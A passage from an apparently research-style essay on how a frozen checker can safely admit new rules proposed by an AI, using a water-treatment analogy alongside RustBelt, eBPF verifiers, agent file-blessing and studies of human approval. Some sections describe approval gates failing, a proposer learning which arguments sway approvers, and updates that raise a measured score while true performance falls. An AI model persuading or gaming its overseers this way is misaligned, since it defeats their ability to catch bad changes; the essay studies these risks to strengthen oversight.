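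The plant could make the same mistake. Suppose its engineers once approved a rule that a disinfected batch still counts as disinfected after a week in the open reservoir. This was true when all disinfected water contained chlorine. If they now approve a rule that lamp-treated water counts as disinfected, the checker can prove that it is still disinfected a week later, although nothing in the water has stopped germs from growing. The two rules are consistent, and each is reasonable on its own.

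RustBelt deals with interactions by fixing what each type means, independently of the compiler's rules. Roughly, the meaning of a type is a condition that a value must satisfy for any code to use it safely as a value of that type. The proof then has three parts:

1. Each of the compiler's ordinary rules is correct under these meanings.
2. Any program that is correct under these meanings runs without invalid memory accesses or data races, in which threads make conflicting use of the same memory without coordination.
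3. Each library with unsafe code satisfies the condition that its public functions' types imply.

Jung and colleagues proved the first two parts once, with the proof assistant Coq. The third part has to be proved separately for each library, and they did this for ten, including Cell and the lock Mutex. Together, the parts imply that a program is safe if its only unsafe code is in libraries that meet their conditions. Someone who writes a new library can learn from the model exactly what to prove, and does not have to compare the new library with every other one.

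The conditions can be demanding. When a thread locks a Mutex, it receives a "guard" that normally releases the lock when the thread has finished with the data. But a program can lose track of the guard, which then never releases the lock. The definition of a safe Mutex therefore has to ensure that the thread's access to the data still ends before anyone else claims sole ownership. An informal reviewer could easily overlook this case. While building their model, the researchers found a previously unknown bug in Rust's standard library.

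RustBelt's proof covers a simplified version of Rust, so it does not cover every detail of the code that Rust programmers run. It leaves out the clean-up after a fatal error and some of the faster memory operations that real libraries use. For Mutex, RustBelt verifies its own simple lock in place of the operating system's.

The plant can borrow the idea of a fixed meaning. Suppose the engineers decide that "disinfected" means "free of live germs, and able to stay so for a week". Anyone who proposes a rule that concludes "disinfected" must then show that the water meets both conditions, and any rule that starts from "disinfected" may rely on both. The storage rule is then fine, at least for water that leaves the reservoir within the week. The lamp doesn't meet the definition without some added chlorine, and the engineers can discover this without thinking about the reservoir.

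But the plant cannot rely on proofs as RustBelt does. In Rust, the harms are invalid memory accesses and data races, which RustBelt can define in terms of the machine. The compiler's rules are too coarse to recognise some safe code, but researchers can prove that code safe using a more detailed model, so they don't have to take the programmer's word for it. Engineers at the plant can use the term's fixed meaning to decide what to test, but they still need evidence from real water.

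Rust is also much more permissive about who may approve an exception, since any programmer can write an unsafe block. Jung and colleagues note that many programmers find they need to, so verifying a fixed set of standard libraries would not be enough.

### Recording what depends on an approval

If the lamp turns out not to work, the plant will want to know which batches it released because of the lamp. Theorem provers can track this kind of dependence with tags, which are labels on a theorem that record what it relies on. When a proof combines several theorems, the result gets all of their tags. *Taxonomy of Approaches to Trusted Extension of Interactive Theorem Provers* lists tags among the ways to use results from outside tools that nobody has formally verified, along with "social process", which roughly means that people come to trust the tool.

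At the plant, every statement that uses the bridge principle would get the tag "lamp", and every statement that uses a dose reading would get the tag "dose meter". The proof that tank 1 is disinfected would have both tags, while a proof from the chlorine axiom would have neither, so a faulty lamp would cast no doubt on it. If the engineers withdraw the lamp, they search for its tag. Some of the batches they find may still be acceptable, because a tank that got both treatments might have a second proof from chlorine alone. The checker can then try to redo the tagged proofs without the lamp.

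The checker has to compute these tags from the proof, like the labels in *L3M*, or the proposer could leave one off. *L3M* also requires any assumption about the outside world to come with a list of observations that would refute it. For example, its theorem that an agent can restore a file to its earlier contents assumes that the storage system returns the data it was given. A single corrupted file would refute that assumption. For the lamp, the list might include a live germ in a batch with a dose of 40 or more. The approvers would then have agreed in advance on what would change their minds, and the laboratory would know what to look for.

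The bridge principle can also be written into the statement as an assumption instead of being added as an axiom. The checker can then prove "if the lamp principle is true and tank 1 received a dose of 45, then tank 1 is disinfected". This follows by logic alone, so proving it requires no trust in the lamp. The plant would release a batch when every assumption in its proof is on a list that people have approved. To withdraw the lamp, they would remove its principle from the list. Before freezing the checker, its designers would have to make it able to handle the new vocabulary and consult the list.

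### Tying an approval to an exact text

A proposer could get approval for one rule and then use another. If the engineers approve a minimum dose of 40 and someone later changes the file to 4, the checker might treat the new rule as approved.

*L3M* guards against this for Makefiles, which list the commands for building a program. An agent may edit a Makefile, but only a person can "bless" it for use. Blessing computes a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the files do. The hash covers the Makefile, the files it directly includes and the scripts its commands call. L3M stores the hash where no agent session can alter it and checks that the files still match before each run. The agent also cannot add arguments to the commands. After any edit, even a harmless one, the Makefile will not run until a person blesses it again.

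The plant's engineers could approve the lamp in the same way. The approved file would contain the meaning of *u*, the bridge principle, its range of validity, the type and position of the dose meter, and the observations that would refute the principle. If the proposer changed 40 to 4, the fingerprint would no longer match and the checker would ignore the rule. Widening the range to include muddy water would also require a new signature.

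The fingerprint covers only what is in the file. The dose meter can drift and its sensor can get dirty while the text stays the same, so the approval should also have an expiry date and a recalibration schedule. L3M's blessing is supposed to apply to the bytes a person has read, but a computer can confirm only that the person gave the command, and a busy person can bless a file without opening it.

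## How much capability refusal costs

Signatures, tags and expiry dates are worth the trouble only if refusal leaves the plant worse off. Critics of refusal claim that it does, and that the loss grows as the proposer improves, because a better proposer produces more proposals that the old terms cannot express.

Let *F* be the value of the best safe plan the proposer can find, and *A* the value of the best one that the checker also accepts. Refusal costs *F* − *A*. Suppose the lamp would save the plant 150 a day and the best chlorine schedule found so far saves 50, so refusal costs 100. If the proposer improves and finds a chlorine schedule that saves 80, the cost drops to 70. The frozen axioms cap *A*, so the cost must eventually grow if *F* keeps rising without limit, but whether *F* does so is an empirical question.

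Some safe plans, like the lamp, have no proof in the old terms. Others have a proof that is too long for the checker to read, but a few abbreviations would shorten it. These two kinds of loss need different remedies, and the evidence for them comes from different sources.

### Repairs that no search can find

In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Chien-Ping Lu uses a small experiment to separate better search from wider permission. The task is to repair a program that takes *d* true-or-false inputs and gives one true-or-false output. The program is a tree whose inputs enter at the bottom in a fixed order. Each of the *d* − 1 nodes above them combines two values with AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one is true). Every node starts as an AND. A target is a complete table of correct outputs, and the checker accepts a repair only if the repaired program's outputs match every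 row.

Under the old permissions, a proposer may change only the bottom row of nodes. Under the expanded permissions, it may change any node. Each editable node has three possible settings, which gives the number of targets within reach:

| Inputs | Old permissions | Expanded permissions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3² = 9 | 3³ = 27 |
| 8 | 3⁴ = 81 | 3⁷ = 2,187 |

For four inputs, one of the targets outside the old permissions is

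(*v*₁ AND *v*₂) OR (*v*₃ AND *v*₄).

When the first two inputs are true and the last two are false, the target output is true. But in any program allowed by the old permissions, the node above *v*₃ and *v*₄ receives two falses, and AND, OR and XOR all turn two falses into false. The top node is still an AND, so the program outputs false. The same argument works for larger trees, even if the proposer may change every node except the top one. It doesn't depend on how the proposer searches, so it covers every possible proposer. It does depend on the restricted grammar, and would fail if a repair could use negation or rearrange the inputs.

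Lu also compared a blind proposer, which submits candidates in a fixed order until the checker accepts one, with a guided proposer. The guided proposer uses the same order, but each rejection reveals one row that the candidate got wrong, and the proposer skips later candidates that contradict any row it has learned. With eight inputs and the expanded permissions, guidance cut the mean number of calls to the verifier from 1,094 to 10.42. Under the old permissions, it cut the mean from 41 to 5.56. Guidance did not affect coverage, because both proposers, given enough calls, solve exactly the targets the permissions allow.

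We can also use Lu's figures to test whether the capability lost to refusal grows. Suppose each proposer gets 35 calls per target, the most the guided proposer ever needed with eight inputs and the expanded permissions. The blind proposer tries the first 35 programs in its order, and each fits a different target.

| Proposer, with 35 calls per target | Targets solved, old permissions | Targets solved, expanded permissions | Lost under the old permissions |
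|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 35 | 35 | None |
| Guided | At most 81 | 2,187 | At least 2,106 |

In this setting, the critics are right that the better proposer loses more under the old permissions. For the blind proposer, wider permissions can even reduce the chance of success within 35 calls, from 43% to under 2% if its target is one of the original 81, because it has many more candidates to try. The loss from the old permissions stops growing once a proposer solves all 2,187 targets.

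The experiment is symbolic and very small. It uses no language model, and its largest program has seven nodes. The guided proposer still examines the candidates it skips, so computing time doesn't fall by as much as the number of calls. The share of targets within the old permissions falls from a third at four inputs to one in 27 at eight because the programs are larger, not because the proposer is better.

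The old permissions also differ somewhat from a vocabulary, because the checker can express the excluded target but has no term for the lamp's ultraviolet dose. In both cases, an argument shows that no proposer can succeed, so a plant that refuses the lamp cannot expect a cleverer proposer to find the missing proof.

### A short proof that needs new words

The best-known example of a proof that is too long without definitions is that of the pigeonhole principle, which states that *n* + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only *n* holes. At the plant, the pigeons could be batches and the holes tanks. Let *p*(*i*, *j*) mean "batch *i* is in tank *j*". The proposer has to refute the claim that every batch is in some tank and no two batches share one.

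Suppose the checker knows only the resolution rule, which infers "*A* or *B*" from the clauses "*A* or *x*" and "*B* or not *x*". A clause is a list of statements joined by "or". A refutation is complete when it reaches the empty clause, which cannot be true. Armin Haken proved in 1985, as *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) recounts, that every resolution refutation of the pigeonhole claim has size at least 2ᶜⁿ for some constant *c* > 0. The obvious refutation has length about 2ⁿ times a polynomial in *n*, and *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds* describes it as almost the best possible.

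In 1976, Stephen Cook had already found a much shorter refutation that uses defined variables. The idea is to turn the claim about *n* + 1 batches and *n* tanks into the same claim about *n* batches and *n* − 1 tanks. Take away the last batch and the last tank. If another batch was in the last tank, move it to the place that the last batch has left. The new variable *q*(*i*, *j*), "batch *i* is in tank *j* after the move", has the definition

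*q*(*i*, *j*) ↔ *p*(*i*, *j*) or (*p*(*i*, *n*) and *p*(*n* + 1, *j*)).

If every batch had its own tank before the move, every remaining batch has its own tank after it. If batches 1 and 2 were both in tank 5 after the move, then either both were there before, one was there with the last batch, or both came from the last tank. In each case, two batches already shared a tank before the move. The proposer repeats the move until only two batches and one tank remain, and those batches can't each have their own tank.

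With 20 tanks, this takes 19 moves. The proposer has to show about 19,000 times that a given pair of batches does not share a given tank, using eight resolution steps each time. With the definitions and the remaining steps, the refutation comes to about 170,000 lines, which is within the plant's limit of a million. Doubling the number of tanks makes the refutation about 16 times longer, which would exceed the limit. By comparison, going from 20 to 40 tanks multiplies 2ⁿ by about a million.

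Unfolding the definitions would undo the reduction in proof size. Each new variable mentions three variables from the round before, so a variable from the last round unfolds into 3¹⁹, or more than a billion, occurrences of original variables. The checker could in principle prove the same results without the definitions, but this proof would be impractically large.

How much a ban on definitions lengthens proofs depends on the checker's logic. Haken's result applies to resolution, which is very weak. Frege systems, the ordinary textbook systems for "and", "or" and "not", can work with formulas of any shape. Cook and Robert Reckhow gave a short pigeonhole proof for Frege systems with definitions, and Samuel Buss later found one without them, according to *The Cook-Reckhow definition* (2019). Nobody has proved that definitions ever shorten Frege proofs as much as they shorten resolution proofs.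 The plant's checker has ordinary arithmetic, so it could count the batches.

A slightly richer language isn't always enough, though. *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle* (Braun, 2026), a preprint written with substantial help from AI models, considers a version of resolution whose lines can also express whether an odd or even number of variables are true. Refutations still grow almost exponentially for a variant of the pigeonhole claim in which each hole's number is written in binary.

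A ban on definitions hurts a proposer only if it can find good ones. Cook's *q*(*i*, *j*) is easy to check but not obvious to invent, so a weak proposer might search for a proof in the original variables whether or not definitions are allowed. Lu's experiment shows the same pattern, but admitting definitions has fewer drawbacks than widening permissions.

### How SAT checkers admit a new variable

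SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make every clause in a set true, routinely face this problem. When no such way exists, they can write a refutation for a small independent checker. DRAT, a widely used format for these refutations, allows new variables without a separate command for definitions.

A DRAT refutation is mainly a list of clauses to add. For each one, the checker first assumes it is false and follows the immediate consequences. If it reaches a contradiction, it accepts the clause. Otherwise, it takes the first item in the clause, say *x*, and finds every clause so far that contains "not *x*". It resolves each of these with the new clause, and accepts the new clause only if every result is trivially true or passes the first test.

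To define *x* as "*a* and *b*", the solver adds three clauses:

1. **"*x* or not *a* or not *b*".** No clause contains "not *x*" yet, so there is nothing to combine and the checker accepts it.
2. **"Not *x* or *a*".** The only clause that contains *x* is the one just added. Combining them gives "*a* or not *a* or not *b*", which is always true.
3. **"Not *x* or *b*".** The same test gives "*b* or not *a* or not *b*", which is also always true.

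If the solver then tried to add *x* by itself, combining it with "not *x* or *a*" would give *a*. The checker would reject the new clause unless it could also confirm *a*.

This rule allows more than definitions. Suppose the only clause is "*a* or *b*". The solver may add *a*, because no clause contains "not *a*", even though "*a* or *b*" does not imply *a*. This is harmless if the solver only needs to determine whether all the clauses can be true together, since any solution in which *a* is false remains a solution when *a* becomes true. It would be dangerous at the plant, where the proposer could add "batch 7 is disinfected" to "batch 7 or batch 8 is disinfected" and release batch 7 when only batch 8 had been disinfected. A checker that authorizes actions could still use the format if it applied the looser test only to variables absent from the original specification. These additions would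 be conservative, because changing the value of a new variable never changes an original one.

A DRAT checker has to find the consequences it needs, which can be slow. In a later format, LRAT, the solver also lists which earlier clauses to use at each step. The checker can then be simple enough to verify in a proof assistant.

### Safe programs that Linux rejects

Linux has a checker in daily use that rejects some safe proposals. Users can load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for jobs such as handling network traffic. Because a bad program could compromise the entire machine, the kernel's eBPF verifier has to prove that each program uses memory safely and terminates before the kernel runs it.

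*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes *s* bytes at the start of an 800-byte buffer, where *s* is between 0 and 800, and then writes at most 800 − *s* bytes after them. The second write therefore ends at byte 800 at the latest. But the verifier stores a separate range for each value, 0 to 800 for the second write's start and 0 to 800 for its length. Those ranges allow a write that reaches byte 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program.

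The verifier has no way to record that the start and the length add up to 800. More computation on the separate ranges wouldn't help, because the same two ranges also fit an unsafe program that writes 800 bytes starting at byte 800. Unlike the lamp, this program needs no new fact about the world. The kernel's rule about staying inside the buffer already covers it, and the verifier only lacks a way to express one step of the proof.

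Hao Sun and Zhendong Su presented a remedy at SOSP, a conference on operating systems, in 2025. Their eBPF Certificate Framework, or BCF, leaves the verifier as it is until it is about to reject a program. Sun (2025) explains the next steps in *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, a proposal to the Linux developers:

1. The kernel goes back over the instructions that led to the problem and records exactly how the program computed each value, without approximating.
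2. It writes down a condition that would have to hold for the program to do harm. For the buffer, this is "*s* is between 0 and 800, and the second write ends after byte 800".
3. An untrusted solver outside the kernel looks for a proof that the condition is impossible.
4. A checker inside the kernel checks the proof. If it is valid, the verifier carries on with the more precise information.

The proof for the buffer example has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Proofs in Sun's tests ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked the largest in about three seconds. BCF recovered 403 of 512 rejected programs, or 79%. The kernel has to trust only the code that writes the condition and a checker of about 5,000 lines, not the solver, which has more than 500,000.

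Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in those 5,000 lines when they tried to formalise the checker. Some rules did incorrect arithmetic, and some steps accepted whatever conclusion the user supplied. They showed that an attacker could forge a proof and get the kernel to accept an unsafe program. The first attempt to recover the rejected programs had therefore also weakened the kernel's safety check. They then wrote Keel, a replacement verified in Lean. It accepted every valid proof in their collection of 1,891 that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 that BCF's checker had wrongly rejected, and it rejected the forgeries. It also ran 1.3 times as fast. A plant could therefore recover plans like these without a lasting loss of safety, but the work took a second team and a formal proof.

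### What a count of rejected programs is worth

A defender of refusal can object that a figure like 403 out of 512 measures coverage rather than value. Alexei Starovoitov (2025), one of the kernel's eBPF maintainers, raised part of this objection on the developers' mailing list. He had looked through many of the roughly 1,500 program files in BCF's collection and found that many of the failures were similar.

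Sun replied that he had reduced the collection from 1,588 files to 512 by removing those that the verifier analysed in the same way. He agreed that many of the remaining cases had similar causes, because he had found them by compiling the same source code with different compiler settings. He also gave further examples that he thought small improvements to the verifier would not fix. So the 79% is good evidence that BCF's method works on this kind of failure, but it isn't an estimate of how many useful programs Linux users lose, because the developers of these projects presumably already had some version that loaded.

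Tests on existing programs can also understate how much capability refusal takes away. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) describes a fix that lets the verifier detect some code that can never run. The fixed verifier accepted five safe test programs that the standard one rejected, but the fix changed no verdicts on 5,563 existing test configurations. It may still be useful in practice, because developers keep and publish programs that load, and abandon or rewrite the rest. A collection of working programs is therefore poor evidence of what the verifier has prevented.

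The rewrites are better evidence. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 changes in which developers of popular eBPF projects had to rework a program that was already safe. The developers of one system, BMC, had to split their code into seven connected programs to stay within the verifier's limits. Other rejections are trivial to avoid. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) shows a correct program of a few lines that the verifier rejects because of how the compiler translated it with optimisation off. In all these cases, the loss is the difference between the original program and the best substitute, which may be some speed or a week of a developer's time.

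The capability lost to refusal may not always grow with the proposer's ability, because a better proposer should also be better at finding substitutes. It might learn to write programs that the verifier can follow, or add checks that run along with the program. The eBPF Foundation describes a project, ePass, that inserts such checks automatically so that valid programs can pass the verifier, which still decides which programs to accept. Losses of this type could well fall as proposers improve. The loss from refusing the lamp is different, because a better proposer can find cheaper chlorine schedules but can't rewrite ultraviolet treatment as a chlorine schedule.

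Some proposals can also be worth far more than others. Lu's old permissions exclude 2,106 targets, but nothing is lost if the only repairs anyone needs are among the other 81. At the plant, a single refused lamp may matter more than 400 refused pumping schedules. Counts are least informative when most of the value lies in a few unusual proposals, which are the ones critics of refusal mostly worry about.

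### Measuring the cost over time

None of these results shows that the cost grows as real AI proposers improve. Lu compares two simple search procedures, and BCF's programs come from human developers.

A log of refusals could understate the loss of capability, because a proposer that learns what its checker refuses may stop submitting such plans. Refusals would then fall while the gap between *F* and *A* widened. A better study would give the same checker and tasks to a series of proposers of increasing ability. In a simulation, each proposer would plan every task twice, once with the checker's approval required and once without it. People with no stake in the proposer would discard the unsafe plans and put a value on the rest. The loss for each proposer is the difference in value between its best safe plan without the checker and its best safe plan with it. If the critics are right, this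 difference will rise with the proposer's ability.

The study would also have to sort the lost plans by cause. To show that a plan's proof is merely too long, researchers could rerun the checker with a higher limit or with definitions allowed. Showing that no proof exists is harder. Lu's protocol for such comparisons requires evidence that excludes every solution under the old rules, and a failed search does not count. For the lamp, it is enough to show that the chlorine axiom leaves open whether the treated batch is disinfected. If overlong proofs caused most of the growth, the plant could deal with it by allowing definitions or using a faster checker, without letting people add primitive terms.

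## Whether human approval stays reliable over many extensions

If most of the plant's losses come from missing primitive terms, people have to approve new ones, and a better proposer may propose dozens. Unlike the lamp proposal, a later one might rest on a quantity that the proposer has learned from sensor records and that no engineer has named. The approvers then have to judge a concept they did not form, and each approval is another chance to make a mistake.

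### Whether people and machines need new shared words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. Some concepts belong only to people, some belong only to machines, and even those that both seem to share probably differ. They argue that people should therefore invent new words for machine concepts. A new word gives people a short way to refer to a concept before they fully understand it, and they can combine it with the rest of their language.

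They also expect new words to reduce wishful thinking. In 2017, researchers found a single unit in a neural network that tracked how positive a text was, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A new label, such as "sentiment-M", would remind people that the machine's concept probably isn't quite the same as theirs. A similar reminder might have helped the official who trusted the word "drinkable" in the plant's log.

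One objection is that existing words are enough, because people can always describe a concept at length. Hewitt and colleagues agree that this may be possible, but consider it too cumbersome. It would be tedious to describe a house at every mention, and a description does not combine with other words as "house" does in "houseboat". This is a good argument for conversation, but it is weaker for approval, because the engineers need to read the long description only once and can test it, which they cannot do with a bare word.

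### Asking a model what its new word means

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google language model. They trained only each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. They tried seven concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. For each, they took 700 questions, added "Give me a ___ answer" with the new word in the gap, and supplied answers that showed the concept. They never described the concept to the model.

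On 100 new questions, the trained words closed on average 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. The word for long answers closed the least, at 36%.

The researchers then asked the model what each word meant. It described the responses for the "wrong answers" word as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". To check such descriptions, the researchers replaced the word in the prompt with its description and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. Descriptions that a second model compiled from the replies to twelve questions closed 83% of the gap on average. The results ranged from 32% for a word that made the model overuse "like" to 127% for the "wrong answers" word, where the answers were even worse than the training examples. The first one-word synonym the model offered closed only 25% on average.

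The model suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the synonym had seemed to be a mistake. The same request cut the median length from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym.

So a description can pass this check and still mislead a person, because the check measures how the description affects a model. The plant's approvers need a version of the check that tests people. They could read the proposer's description of a new term, predict which of twenty unfamiliar batches it applies to, and compare their answers with the proposer's. A good score would show that they understood the term, but the rule that uses it might still be false.

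The seven concepts also came from people, who knew in advance what each word should mean. The concept closest to a machine's own was "likely", for answers that a stronger Gemini model considers more probable than a reference answer. With a trained word for this, 67% of Gemma's answers qualified, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. A model can apparently learn a concept that is hard to put into words, but this does not show that people can. Hewitt acknowledges in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that he and his colleagues do not yet know when models can describe what they have learned.

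### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess provides some direct evidence about people. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for concepts that human players lack. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers that scored higher along AlphaZero's chosen line of play than along inferior ones. They first kept only the concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero had not mastered but could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only those that fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

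Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

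Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. The sample was tiny, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves.

The study suggests that top experts can learn some machine concepts from examples. But a puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so a grandmaster who found a flaw in AlphaZero's plan would have scored nothing for it. Finding such flaws is an approver's main job. An engineer who understands a term can predict what the proposer will say about the next batch, but to approve a rule that uses the term, the engineer also has to know whether the water is safe when the proposer says it is.

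A safety rule must also be exact, because the plant's checker needs a definite measurement and threshold. Schut and colleagues could describe the concepts only roughly, and warn that their explanations may not capture them fully. This doesn't matter much in chess, where players can use an idea without knowing precisely where it stops applying. But an approver at the plant who has learned a concept from examples may be unable to say whether the threshold is in the right place.

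### How small errors add up

Suppose the approvers reject 99% of bad rules. If the proposer submits 100 bad ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The approvers can be stricter, but then they will also reject more good rules.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates the best possible trade-off for a gate that judges proposals from evidence. Imagine that the evidence gives each proposal a score. The scores of good and bad proposals form two bell curves of the same width, with averages *d* standard deviations apart. For each of *N* proposals, take the chance that the gate would approve it if it were bad, and let the total risk budget *B* be the sum of these chances. Then the expected number of good proposals that pass is at most

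*N* × Φ(Φ⁻¹(*B*/*N*) + *d*),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The best policy divides the risk equally, because each further bit of risk spent on the same proposal gains less than the one before.

For 100 proposals and a total risk of 0.1, each proposal gets a risk of 0.001, so the gate must set its threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the average bad proposal. If all 100 proposals are good and *d* is 1, the average one falls 2.09 standard deviations short of the threshold, and only about 2 pass (1.8%). If *d* is 3, the average one falls just 0.09 short, and about 46 pass. If only half the proposals are good, half as many good ones pass.

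A gate with *d* = 1 is far from useless at comparing proposals. Given one good and one bad proposal, it would score the good one higher 76% of the time, and with *d* = 3 it would do so 98% of the time. The formula gives these ceilings for a total risk of 0.1:

| Proposals | *d* = 1 | *d* = 2 | *d* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 14 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 43 | 236 |

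With a fixed risk budget, a smaller share of good proposals passes as the number of proposals rises. At *d* = 3, the share drops from 75% in the first row to 24% in the last. A plant that expects most of the value to come from a few new terms might therefore let the proposer submit only its ten best requests.

This single-author preprint is about automatic gates on changes to a model's parameters, so it applies to human reviewers only by analogy. Nobody knows *d* for a panel of water engineers, and their judgments may not follow bell curves. Scrivens reports values of only 0.06 to 0.09 for three physical systems. At those values, with 100 proposals and the same risk budget, fewer than one good proposal in 700 would pass. Engineers with laboratory results presumably do much better.

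Scrivens's solution is to replace judgment with proof. For example, if a controller is known to keep a certain distance from every obstacle, a gate can safely accept any change too small to use up that distance. Such a gate never accepts a bad change, and the proportion of good changes it accepts need not fall. But the plant already has a gate that requires proof, and the lamp cannot pass it.

Better evidence can still help. If *k* tests each have separation *d* and independent errors, together they have separation *d*√*k*. Nine tests with *d* = 1 would match one with *d* = 3 and raise the ceiling from about 2 to about 46. Nine engineers who read the same report from the proposer would add much less, because an error in the report would mislead all of them. The separation could shrink over time if the proposer learns which arguments persuade the approvers and uses them for bad proposals as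 well as good ones.

### Updates that each look like progress

Stricter approval doesn't help if every decision relies on the same incomplete measure. Moser and colleagues prove this with a program that has a set of tasks and a time limit. The measured score is the number of tasks it completes within the limit, and the true score is the number it completes at all.

With six tasks, the first program completes all of them, but too slowly for any to count. With each update, the program completes one slow task quickly and stops completing another.

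| Updates so far | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

With 2*k* tasks, *k* updates raise the measured score from 0 to *k* while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*. This can happen without deception or measurement error. Human approvers who rely on the measured score would accept every update.

At the plant, the approvers might judge each new rule by its cost and by the germ count at the tank. Each rule could lower both while slightly reducing the chlorine that reaches the pipes. After ten such approvals, the tank readings might be the best on record while people at the far end of town drink water contaminated in the pipes.

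Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally evaluating the program with a larger time budget to reveal the tasks it has given up. The plant could similarly test water from taps all over town. It should compare the results with those from before the first extension, because comparing them with last month's would show only the latest small loss.

### Defects in approved Rust code

Rust's unsafe blocks are a real-world example of people vouching for many exceptions to a checker's rules. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) describes an audit of 16 Rust libraries and the Linux kernel's Rust layer by AI agents. It reports 225 instances of undefined behaviour, in which a program does something the language gives no guarantees about. All but 23 could be triggered by a program with no unsafe code of its own. In those cases, the programmer calling the library had followed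 the compiler's rules, and the fault was in library code that its developers had wrongly presented as safe.

*UnsafeChecker* (2026) reports a broader search that ran an automatic tool on more than 100,000 libraries. The tool raised so many alarms that the researchers manually checked a random sample of about 10,000 libraries, confirming 114 bugs in 83 of them. The affected libraries were widely used and actively maintained. A Rust working group has also collected over 900 known vulnerabilities in public Rust code, though that list isn't limited to unsafe code (*Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks*, 2026).

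On the other side, Google (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities are about 1,000 times less dense in Android's Rust code than in its C and C++ code. This figure covers all the Rust code, not just the unsafe blocks. Google had one near miss, an overflow in Rust code that could have let an attacker run programs on a device remotely. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the overflow never reached a public release and that Android's memory allocator made it impossible to exploit anyway.

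So a system where people approve exceptions can be far safer than the older alternative and still contain hundreds of mistaken approvals. These figures count defects, not the exceptions people examined, so they don't give the chance that any one approval is wrong. The plant's approvers also have a harder task. Rust programmers are not usually trying to get a bug past anyone, and a testing tool can often demonstrate a memory error by running the code. A false rule about germs might be discovered only when people fall ill.

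### Testing the approvers

A plant could try to measure how reliable its approvers are before it trusts them with more terms. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) did this for automatic reviewers on a platform where AI agents improve themselves. One reviewer, a language model, scored sets of training data for diversity and was instructed to penalise sets dominated by a few tasks. In the setting the platform used, it returned a score of 0.250 in all 40 runs, however lopsided the data was. It never reported an error, so people had assumed it was working.

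Wang and Qi recommend removing the property from the input. If the score stays the same, the reviewer is ignoring that property. The same test would work on people. An organiser could give the approvers the lamp's file without the germ tests, or a rule known to be false, and see whether they sign it.

Very low error rates are hard to confirm this way. Wang and Qi calculate that to show that a reviewer passes at most 5% of bad cases, the reviewer must catch every one of about 59 separate bad cases. By the same arithmetic, confirming the rate of one in a thousand in the Scrivens example would take about 3,000. No panel of engineers will review 3,000 test rules carefully, so the operators of a plant who want 100 extensions at a total risk of 0.1 would have to take much of their approvers' reliability on trust.

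### Taking a term back

Mistakes matter less if the plant can reverse them. Wang and Qi measured how well reversal works for edits to the written instructions of an AI agent that handles airline bookings. Because the agent's results vary between runs, they first ran the unchanged agent twice, and 95% of the test tasks had the same outcome both times. When they edited the instructions and then restored a saved copy of the old ones, the outcomes again matched on 95% of tasks.

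They then hid the old instructions and had a program write new ones to undo the change. Three attempts matched the original agent's outcomes on 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, compared with 98% for the unchanged agent on the same tasks. The three attempts were similar to one another, and the platform's reviewer rejected them all, so this is limited evidence about reconstruction in general, but it supports keeping an exact copy of every earlier version.

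Even restoring a perfect copy does not undo what happened while the edits were in force. During that time, the edits changed the outcomes of 17% of tasks beyond the normal variation. Over three edits, 18 outcomes improved and 20 got worse, so the average score barely moved and hid these changes.

Wang and Qi tested each change by itself, whereas a plant's approvals build on one another. Suppose the engineers approve the lamp, and a year later they approve a cheap germ sensor with the rule

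if *s*(*x*) ≤ 3, then *x* is disinfected.

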